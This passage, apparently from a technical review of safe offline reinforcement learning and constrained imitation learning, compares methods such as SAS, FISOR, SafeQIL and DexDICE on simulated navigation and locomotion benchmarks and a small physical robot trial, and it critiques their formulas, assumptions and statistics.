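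The second test in step 4 is meant to favour trajectories that settle into frequently visited pairs, but the printed formula does the opposite. It counts the steps on which G_SAS does not increase. G_SAS is the lowest peak energy among the first set of trajectories minus the energy of the current pair, so it falls when the energy rises. The count is therefore highest for trajectories that move steadily towards rarer pairs. Adding this stage still lowered cost in all three tasks where Han and colleagues tested it separately, so either the code differs from the formula or the stage helps for another reason.

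Han and colleagues also bound the probability that the chosen trajectory leaves the set of familiar pairs. The bound shrinks as SAS generates more imagined trajectories, but it assumes the pairs in a trajectory are drawn independently and does not include real costs. In one navigation task, raising the number of imagined trajectories from 5 to 100 increased the cost.

### Results on twelve navigation tasks

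The main tests use the goal, box and button tasks of Safety Gymnasium, each with a simple "point" robot and with a car, at two levels of difficulty, for 12 tasks in total. Han and colleagues score cost as in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, with the same three budgets, 20 episodes and three random seeds. Under this scoring, an average normalised cost of at most 1 counts as safe.

Adding SAS to a constrained decision transformer, which was trained with cost labels, lowered its average cost from 1.18 to 0.895 and hardly changed its average reward (0.389 to 0.392). Cost fell on nine of the 12 tasks. The number of safe tasks rose from three to nine, though four of those safe tasks had costs between 0.94 and 0.98. The costs listed without SAS are identical to those Liu and colleagues published in 2023, so the two averages may come from separately trained networks, in which case SAS may not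 account for the whole difference.

The plain decision transformer gives a clearer test. It learned without cost labels, and Han and colleagues ran it with several kinds of prompt. The table averages their results over the 12 tasks.

| Prompt | Reward | Cost | Episodes with any cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.374 | 1.24 | 89% |
| From a random imagined trajectory | 0.392 | 1.13 | 90% |
| From the trajectory with the highest peak energy | 0.375 | 1.17 | 88% |
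| SAS | 0.401 | 1.03 | 87% |

SAS lowered cost on 11 of the 12 tasks compared with no prompt. But a random prompt achieved more than half of the average reduction, and even a prompt from the trajectory with the most unusual step helped, so much of the benefit comes from having any prompt. SAS also had a lower cost than the random prompt on 11 tasks, though the differences on single tasks are often small compared with the standard deviations of SAS's costs, which range from 0.08 to 0.26.

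This network is not given the budget, so its normalised cost can be converted into steps. If each costly step costs 1, an average of 1.24 corresponds to about 43 costly steps per episode and 1.03 to about 35. Most episodes still include some costly steps. With SAS, the share of episodes with any cost ranged from 48% to 100% across tasks. On the harder car-and-buttons task, SAS had an average cost of 0.84, which counts as safe, but every episode incurred some cost.

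### A comparison with cost labels

The closest comparison is with FISOR, a method that looks ahead in the same way but uses costs. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces it as a way to train a new policy from a fixed dataset with cost labels. For each state, FISOR estimates the worst violation ahead if the agent acts as safely as possible. The formula resembles the one for Lyapunov density models, with a violation score in place of −log P. Where a violation is avoidable, FISOR trains the policy to pursue reward using only actions that keep the violation avoidable. Elsewhere, it trains the policy to make the violation as small as possible.

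Han and colleagues compare the constrained transformer with SAS to FISOR on 14 tasks and conclude that the transformer generally earns more reward, while FISOR has lower cost. Six of those tasks use the point robot, on which Zheng and colleagues report no results. Five of the six FISOR entries for these tasks match figures that Zheng and colleagues give for something else, such as a car task or an average over tasks, so the point-robot rows are not usable evidence.

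The other eight tasks come from a different simulator, Bullet-Safety-Gym, and their FISOR entries match those in the original paper. FISOR had lower cost on all eight and higher reward on five. Its cost advantage is probably larger than it looks, because Zheng and colleagues divide costs on these tasks by a budget of only 5.

Both papers also report results for the six car tasks in Safety Gymnasium. FISOR incurred a cost of about 5 per episode, compared with about 32 for the plain transformer with SAS. Its average reward was also lower, at 0.16 versus 0.33, because FISOR is designed to avoid every violation rather than allow violations up to a budget. The choice between them depends on whether a few costly steps are acceptable and whether the designer has cost labels for training.

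### When frequent does not mean safe

SAS chooses prompts without cost labels and relies on frequent situations being safe. Han and colleagues attribute its success to the benchmark's data, in which expert demonstrations concentrate in safe regions. They name "reliance on data density rather than explicit cost constraints" as a limitation and add that any safety guarantee depends on what the dataset covers. The derivation in their appendix does not remove this dependence, because its conditions do not bound total cost.

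Good coverage is not enough either, because a dataset can cover hazards thoroughly. Liu and colleagues deliberately included risky behaviour in the benchmark. They trained experts under a range of cost limits, then removed some trajectories wherever many had similar total reward and cost. The unsafe share of the remaining data varies by task. The cost of a policy that copies all the data is a rough measure of that share, and Han and colleagues report this cost for the 12 navigation tasks and for 12 others, in which robots run along a track or circle an area.

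| Average normalised cost | 12 navigation tasks | 12 running and circling tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying all the data | 1.06 | 3.82 |
| Plain transformer with SAS | 1.03 | 1.63 |
| Constrained transformer | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| Constrained transformer with SAS | 0.895 | 0.40 |

(The first figure uses the cost of 1.05 that Liu and colleagues report for one task. Han and colleagues print it as 10.5, which raises the average to 1.85.)

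On the running and circling tasks, where the data have much higher costs, the plain transformer with SAS exceeded the limit every time, while the constrained transformer with SAS always stayed within it. The results suggest that choosing familiar behaviour works best when the network has already learned from cost labels which behaviour is safe, though the two networks differ in more than their use of costs.

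Another task in the benchmark, in which a simulated running robot must obey a speed limit, would be a harder test of SAS, but Han and colleagues did not test SAS on it. Liu and colleagues found that copying all the data for this task gave a cost of 13.1, compared with 0.54 for copying only the safe trajectories. At budgets of 20, 40 and 80, a cost of 13.1 means breaking the limit on about 450 of 1,000 steps. Speeding is so common in these data that a preference for frequent behaviour could easily encourage it.

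Tests of SAS on walking and hopping robots used data of different quality and counted an episode as a failure if it ended early. With expert data, SAS reduced the hopping robot's failures from 5% to 3% of episodes. With data from a mediocre policy, the hopping robot failed in every episode with or without SAS. But with data recorded while a two-legged robot was still learning to walk, SAS reduced failures from 100% to 60%.

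A density score can favour hazardous pairs even when most of the behaviour in a dataset is safe, because it applies to each pair individually. Suppose experts spend 96% of their time in 9,600 safe places and 4% in 40 hazardous places near the goal, spread evenly within each group. Each safe place then gets 0.01% of the visits and each hazardous place gets 0.1%. A minimum density of 0.05% would exclude every safe place and keep every hazard. Density can stand in for safety only if each hazardous pair is rarer than the safe pairs the agent needs, and a small total share of time in hazards does not guarantee this.

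The score can favour unsafe behaviour if it is frequent. Suppose the delivery robot's data come from drivers who cut through the crowded square on 80% of trips. The square then has an occupancy of 0.398 and the side street 0.0995, so the peak energy is −ln 0.398 = 0.92 for a trip through the square and 2.31 for a trip by the side street. SAS's first stage therefore chooses the square whenever the imagined trajectories include both routes, and the robot's prompt contains the costly route. If the drivers use the square on only 20% of trips, the energies are reversed and the first stage chooses the side street. Crossing the square has a cost of 1 in both cases, but the calculation doesn't use this cost.

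## Experiments that imitate safe demonstrators

An exact copy of a safe demonstrator satisfies the cost constraint. A close copy also satisfies it if the demonstrator's expected cost is below the limit by at least the amount the copy adds. Training never produces an exact copy, so experiments are needed to measure how much imitators deviate from the demonstrator and how much this raises expected cost.

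### Experts with no slack

If the limit is the expert's own expected cost, an imitator violates it by exceeding that cost at all. Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this case on 12 simulated tasks. They assume the learner can measure costs, for example with a battery sensor, but knows neither the reward nor the budget, so it must keep its expected cost at or below the expert's. Six tasks come from Safety Gym, and the other six are standard movement tasks to which they added a cost of 1 for each step on which the robot moves too fast or acts too forcefully. They trained each expert policy under a cost limit and collected ten trajectories from it.

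GAIL, which trains a policy to match the expert's visits, had excess cost on all 12 tasks. The average excess, counting any cost below the expert's as zero excess, ranged from 2% of the expert's cost for a hopping robot to 72% for HalfCheetah, a running robot. HalfCheetah's excess was 392 costly steps in an episode of 1,000, so the total variation distance (TV) between GAIL's and the expert's visit frequencies must have been at least 0.39 on average. GAIL still earned 95% of the expert's reward on this task, so a high reward does not show that an imitator has matched the expert's visits.

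Shao and colleagues propose three methods that also use the measured costs. The first adds a penalty to GAIL that grows while the imitator's cost exceeds the expert's. The second tunes that penalty on held-out data. The third imitates the expert while the cost is within the limit and otherwise only reduces cost. These methods had no excess on five, six and seven tasks respectively, and their largest excess on any task was 13 costly steps. IQ-Learn, an imitation method that doesn't use costs, had no excess on nine tasks, but largely because it failed at them, never earning more than 36% of the expert's reward on any of the nine.

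### Matching the expert's actions

Papadopoulos and Vouros study a learner that is given the reward but not the costs. Their method, SCOPIL, maximises reward while limiting the average KL divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the policy's in the states the expert visited. If the expert always picks the same action in a given state, this divergence is the average of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrated pairs. A demonstrated action adds 0.11 to the sum if the policy picks it with probability 0.9, and 2.3 if the policy picks it with probability 0.1. A Lagrange multiplier gives imitation more weight while the divergence is above the limit and less once it is below.

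The test is a marble game in which the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole. In the simplest version, the ball must not drop below a line or enter a circle. Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstration games for each version and trained ten policies on each. They compared SCOPIL with SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard method that ignores constraints, and with ICRL (inverse constrained reinforcement learning), which infers a constraint from the demonstrations and trains a policy to respect it. The table gives the average number of violations per game.

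| Version | Demonstrations | SCOPIL | ICRL | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line, one circle | 0.025 | 0.087 | 1.54 | 1.99 |
| Same, with demonstrations passing the circle on both sides | 0.025 | 0.025 | – | – |
| Two lines, seven circles | 0.05 | 1.71 | – | – |

In the second row, SCOPIL and the demonstrator each had one violation in 40 games. The demonstrator's violation occurred at a starting position, and the test games began from the same positions, so SCOPIL apparently made no avoidable mistake. With more constraints, SCOPIL had 34 times as many violations as the demonstrator, and the number varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 2.6). The tests do not show how SCOPIL would perform from a new starting position.

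### Lowering the value of unfamiliar states

SCOPIL compares actions only in states that the expert visited, so its imitation term gives no guidance once the policy has left them. SafeQIL, which Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, developed next, deals with those other states. A discriminator estimates the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations, and the learner receives the mixed reward

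φ(s)·r(s,a) + (1−φ(s))·log φ(s).

For a task reward of 1, this gives 0.89 in a state with φ = 0.9 and −1.97 in a state with φ = 0.1. An action that leads back to familiar states gains value, so the policy can learn to recover from a mistake.

SafeQIL also caps the estimated value of actions in unfamiliar states. It finds the most similar demonstrated state and penalises any value above the estimate for that state. (The printed formula picks the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one.) The cap is meant to stop a large expected reward from leading the policy into states that no demonstration has shown to be safe.

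Human players used a keyboard to demonstrate each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks 40 times, without incurring any cost. The table compares SafeQIL with three other methods. SAC-GAIL, which combines SAC with GAIL's discriminator, is an example of imitation by matching visits. VICRL is related to ICRL and estimates how probable different constraints are. Each entry gives the average cost per episode, with the reward in brackets.

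| Task | Humans | SafeQIL | SAC-GAIL | VICRL | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, Goal | 0 (11.4) | 34.2 (5.3) | 44.8 (7.2) | 63.0 (21.9) | 49.2 (27.5) |
| Point robot, Circle | 0 (24.3) | 29.3 (27.1) | 34.0 (11.9) | 5.5 (26.3) | 392.2 (58.8) |
| Car, Button | 0 (14.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) | 98.2 (0.1) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 299.3 (19.5) |
| Car, Push | 0 (7.5) | 57.2 (−0.6) | 88.0 (0.8) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 245.4 (1.5) |

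An exact copy of the human demonstrators would have incurred no cost. In the Goal task, SAC-GAIL spent about 4.5% of each 1,000-step episode in places the humans never entered, so the total variation distance (TV) between its visit frequencies and theirs was at least about 0.045. With the budget of 25 that Ji and colleagues use, a policy that imitates a zero-cost demonstrator is guaranteed to be feasible only if the TV is at most 0.025.

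SafeQIL had a lower average cost than SAC-GAIL on every task, but it too would exceed a budget of 25 on all four, and it earned less reward than SAC-GAIL on three. Some of these differences are uncertain because each task had only three training runs, and SafeQIL's cost on the Button task had a standard deviation of 73. The cap on values did not clearly help. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed it in the Goal task, the average cost fell from 34.2 to 29.0, although the cost varied more between runs.

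### A safe demonstrator and a fast one

People who demonstrate a task safely are often slow, and a policy that copies them faithfully will be slow too. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns from two demonstrators, one who is safe but may be slow and one who performs well but may be unsafe. The learner is given no rewards or costs and cannot practise in the environment, but it has a larger collection of unlabelled trajectories that show how the environment responds to actions.

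Let d_S, d_P and d_U be the occupancy measures of the safe demonstrator, the high-performing one and the unlabelled data. DexDICE looks for the occupancy measure d that solves

minimise KL(d‖d_P)

subject to the flow equations, d(s,a) ≥ 0, and Σ d(s,a) = 1, where the sum runs over the support of d_S.

The last condition restricts the policy to pairs that the safe demonstrator visits, but does not limit how often the policy visits each one. The KL divergence also rules out pairs that the high-performing demonstrator never visits, so the task must be possible using only pairs that both demonstrators visit.

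Suppose the delivery robot can choose between the square, the side street and a slower riverside path, each of which takes one step. The fast driver uses them on 80%, 15% and 5% of trips. The safe driver never uses the square, and takes the side street on 10% of trips and the riverside path on 90%. DexDICE's ideal policy avoids the square and keeps the fast driver's proportions for the other two routes, so it takes the side street on 75% of trips. A policy that minimised the sum of its KL divergences from both drivers would also avoid the square, but would take the side street on only 37% of trips.

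To solve the problem from fixed data, Seo and colleagues write d as d_U times an unknown weight w, as Ko and colleagues do in their offline method. With a multiplier ν(s) for each flow equation and a multiplier λ for the support condition, the best weight is

w(s,a) = exp( log(d_P/d_U) + λ·1_S + γE[ν(s′)] − ν(s) − 1 ),

where 1_S is 1 inside the safe support and 0 outside, and s′ is the next state. The first term favours what the high-performing demonstrator does, and λ multiplies the weight of every pair in the safe support by e^λ. Training adjusts ν and λ. The final policy comes from behavioural cloning of the unlabelled data, with each action counted in proportion to its weight.

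### Estimating the safe support

Ten demonstrations cannot include every pair that the safe demonstrator might visit, so DexDICE has to estimate the support. It trains a discriminator to tell safe demonstrations from unlabelled data and converts its output into an estimate of d_S/d_U. A pair with a high ratio is more typical of the safe demonstrator than of the data as a whole. SAS uses only a pair's frequency.

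The estimated support contains every pair whose ratio is above a threshold. A single setting, κ, determines the threshold by specifying the share of safe demonstration pairs that may fall below it. With 10,000 such pairs and κ = 0.01, the method rejects those with the lowest ratios, slightly fewer than 100 in all. Raising κ makes the estimated support smaller.

### The theorem and its assumptions

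Seo and colleagues prove that an ideal policy confined to the estimated support has, with high probability, no visits at all to the unsafe region. They define this region as the pairs in the unlabelled data that lie outside the safe demonstrator's support. A perfect discriminator would give each pair the score d_S/(d_S + d_U), which is zero in the unsafe region and positive in the safe support. The proof assumes the following:

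- Every pair that the safe demonstrator visits is harmless.
- The n safe pairs that set the threshold are independent draws from d_S.
- With probability at least 1−δ/2, the trained discriminator's score is within ε of the perfect score at every pair.
- The policy visits only pairs that occur in the unlabelled data, and its frequency at each pair is at most a fixed multiple of the data's.
- Perfect scores are above some margin μ for all but a share κ₀ of the safe demonstrator's visits, and μ is more than 2ε.

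If, in addition,

**κ > κ₀ + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))**,

then the ideal policy's occupancy of the unsafe region is exactly zero with probability at least 1−δ.

The proof shows that the threshold rejects every unsafe pair. An unsafe pair has a perfect score of zero, so its estimated score is at most ε. A safe pair with an estimated score of μ−ε or less has a perfect score of at most μ, and pairs with perfect scores that low make up a share κ₀ of the safe demonstrator's visits. By Hoeffding's inequality, they probably make up a share below κ of the n sampled pairs. The threshold cuts off a share κ of the sample, so it must be at least μ−ε. Since μ is more than 2ε, the threshold is above ε and therefore above every unsafe pair's estimated score.

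The benchmark experiments do not meet these conditions. For κ = 0.01 and δ = 5%, the formula requires more than 18,400 independent safe pairs, even if κ₀ is zero. Ten trajectories of 1,000 steps provide 10,000 pairs, and successive steps are not independent. Even if they were, the confidence would be at most 73%. The safe demonstrations in the benchmark also have some cost. Seo and colleagues count a trajectory as safe if its total cost is below a limit of 20, 40 or 80. The safe support can therefore include hazards, and a policy that stays inside it can still exceed the limit.

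### Results on 38 simulated tasks

The benchmark reuses data from Liu and colleagues for 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and nine driving tasks. High-performing demonstrations are trajectories with higher reward than 90% of the safe trajectories, whatever their cost. For each task, DexDICE received ten safe demonstrations, ten high-performing ones and the whole dataset without labels, with κ set to 0.01. Seo and colleagues trained five policies per task and tested each over 50 episodes.

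The experiments compared DexDICE with two variants of an earlier method, DemoDICE. Both variants replace the support condition with a penalty for differing from the safe demonstrator's visit frequencies. DemoDICE-S learns its weights from the safe demonstrations, and DemoDICE-U learns them from the unlabelled data. TraC classifies whole trajectories as desirable or undesirable, here with rewards and costs estimated from the demonstrations. The second column of numbers in the table counts the tasks on which a method earned the most reward among those within the cost limit, including near-ties.

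| Method | Tasks within cost limit | Best safe method | Reward, Safety-Gymnasium | Reward, Bullet | Reward, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| DemoDICE-S | 32 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| TraC | 29 | 9 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| DemoDICE-U | 12 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Cloning the high performers | 5 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

DemoDICE-S stayed within the limit on one more task than DexDICE, so the support condition did not make policies safer overall. DexDICE did earn more reward, averaging 0.45 across all 38 tasks compared with 0.32 for DemoDICE-S. This fits the idea that matching a slow demonstrator's visit frequencies makes a policy slow.

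DexDICE did worst on a task in which a car drives in circles, where its cost was twice the limit. Choosing the best κ for each task afterwards would have brought 36 tasks within the limit, but a designer without cost labels could not make that choice. FISOR, the method that looks ahead for avoidable violations, met the limit on 34 tasks when given the true costs, but usually earned less reward.

In further tests on six tasks, DexDICE had trouble when it received only two safe demonstrations, because it could not estimate the support reliably. It also failed when only about 5% of the high-performing demonstrations were safe, which left little overlap between the two demonstrators.

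### Why the guarantee does not cover the trained policy

The theorem applies to a policy that never leaves the estimated support. The trained policy draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution, which gives some probability density to every possible action, so the policy can always pick an action outside the support. The weights add to the problem because a finite λ reduces the weight of pairs outside the support, but not to zero.

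Seo and colleagues measured this gap on six tasks. On average, 14.88% of the policy's steps fell outside the estimated support. They added a filter that scores each proposed action and, if the score is too low, adjusts the action to raise its score until it passes. The filter reduced the share of steps outside the support to 0.88%, lowered average cost from 0.45 to 0.36 of the limit, and lowered average reward from 0.65 to 0.62. Some steps still fall outside because a state may have no action inside the support, or the search may stop before finding one.

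These shares would bound the cost if every pair in the estimated support were harmless. With a maximum cost of 1 per step, a policy that spends 0.88% of a 1,000-step episode outside the support could incur a cost of at most 8.8, within a budget of 25. At 14.88%, the bound is 149. But the bound is often far above the true cost. For the running robot HalfCheetah, 38% of steps were outside the support without the filter, yet the policy averaged about 10 costly steps per episode. Most of the unfamiliar actions were harmless, and the theorem does not explain why.

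### Ten trials on a physical robot

In the robot trial, a four-wheeled SUMMIT-XL Steel with laser scanners had to drive past two obstacles to a goal. One operator recorded 114 runs with a joystick, including ten fast, aggressive ones and ten slow, careful ones. DexDICE used κ = 0.2. The robot was in unsafe range whenever a scanner measured an obstacle closer than 0.65 metres, slightly more than the robot's radius. Seo and colleagues first checked the policies in a simulator and then ran each method ten times on the robot.

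| Method | Goals reached | Time to goal | Time in unsafe range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the careful runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.81% |
| Cloning runs filtered by estimated support | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.38% |
| FISOR with estimated costs | 8 of 10 | 16.9 s | 4.89% |
| DemoDICE-U | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.69% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0.00% |

The policy that copied only the careful operator still spent 3.81% of its time too close to an obstacle, and it took more than twice as long as DexDICE. DemoDICE-U came closest to matching DexDICE. It failed twice, and both times the robot took overcautious detours and ran out of time.

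The trial shows that the method can work on real hardware with demonstrations from a person, but it is too small to show that violations are rare. If each run had a 26% chance of a violation, ten runs in a row would still have none about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%, the robot would need 299 runs without a violation.

The difference in goals reached is also uncertain. If DexDICE and DemoDICE-U were equally reliable and two of their 20 combined runs failed, both failures would occur in DemoDICE-U's runs 24% of the time. All the runs used the same arena and obstacles, so they provide little evidence about other layouts. They also don't show whether a second policy trained in the same way would do as well.

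### Slack and closeness across the studies

The studies differ in how far the demonstrator's expected cost was below the cost limit and in how closely the imitator matched the demonstrator's visit frequencies. Their main results give only indirect evidence of how close the match was.

| Experiment | Demonstrator's slack | What training matched | Evidence of closeness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
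| GAIL in Shao and colleagues | None | Visits | Reward and excess cost | Excess cost on 12 of 12 tasks |
| SCOPIL | Almost none if no violation is acceptable | Actions in the expert's states | Violations and trajectory length | 0.025 to 1.71 violations per game |
| SAC-GAIL | The whole budget | Visits | Cost, which implies a TV of at least 0.045 on one task | Cost of 34 to 98 |
| SafeQIL | The whole budget | States, together with reward | Cost, which implies a TV of at least 0.034 on one task | Cost of 29 to 70 |
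| DexDICE, simulated | Some, amount varies by task | High performer's visits within the safe support | Share of steps outside the estimated support, on six tasks | Within the limit on 31 of 38 tasks |

The two GAIL experiments failed for different reasons. The experts in Shao and colleagues' experiment had no slack, so even a small error in the wrong direction was a violation. The human demonstrators had the most slack possible, but SAC-GAIL's visit frequencies differed too much from theirs to meet a budget of 25.

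DexDICE does not try to match the safe demonstrator's frequencies, so the demonstrator's slack does not guarantee that the policy is feasible. If the safe demonstrations contain no hazards, the share of time the policy spends outside their support limits its cost directly. If they contain hazards, as the benchmark's may, a designer also needs to know how often the new policy visits those hazards. CoCoRL, the method of Lindner and colleagues, limits such frequencies through feature averages.
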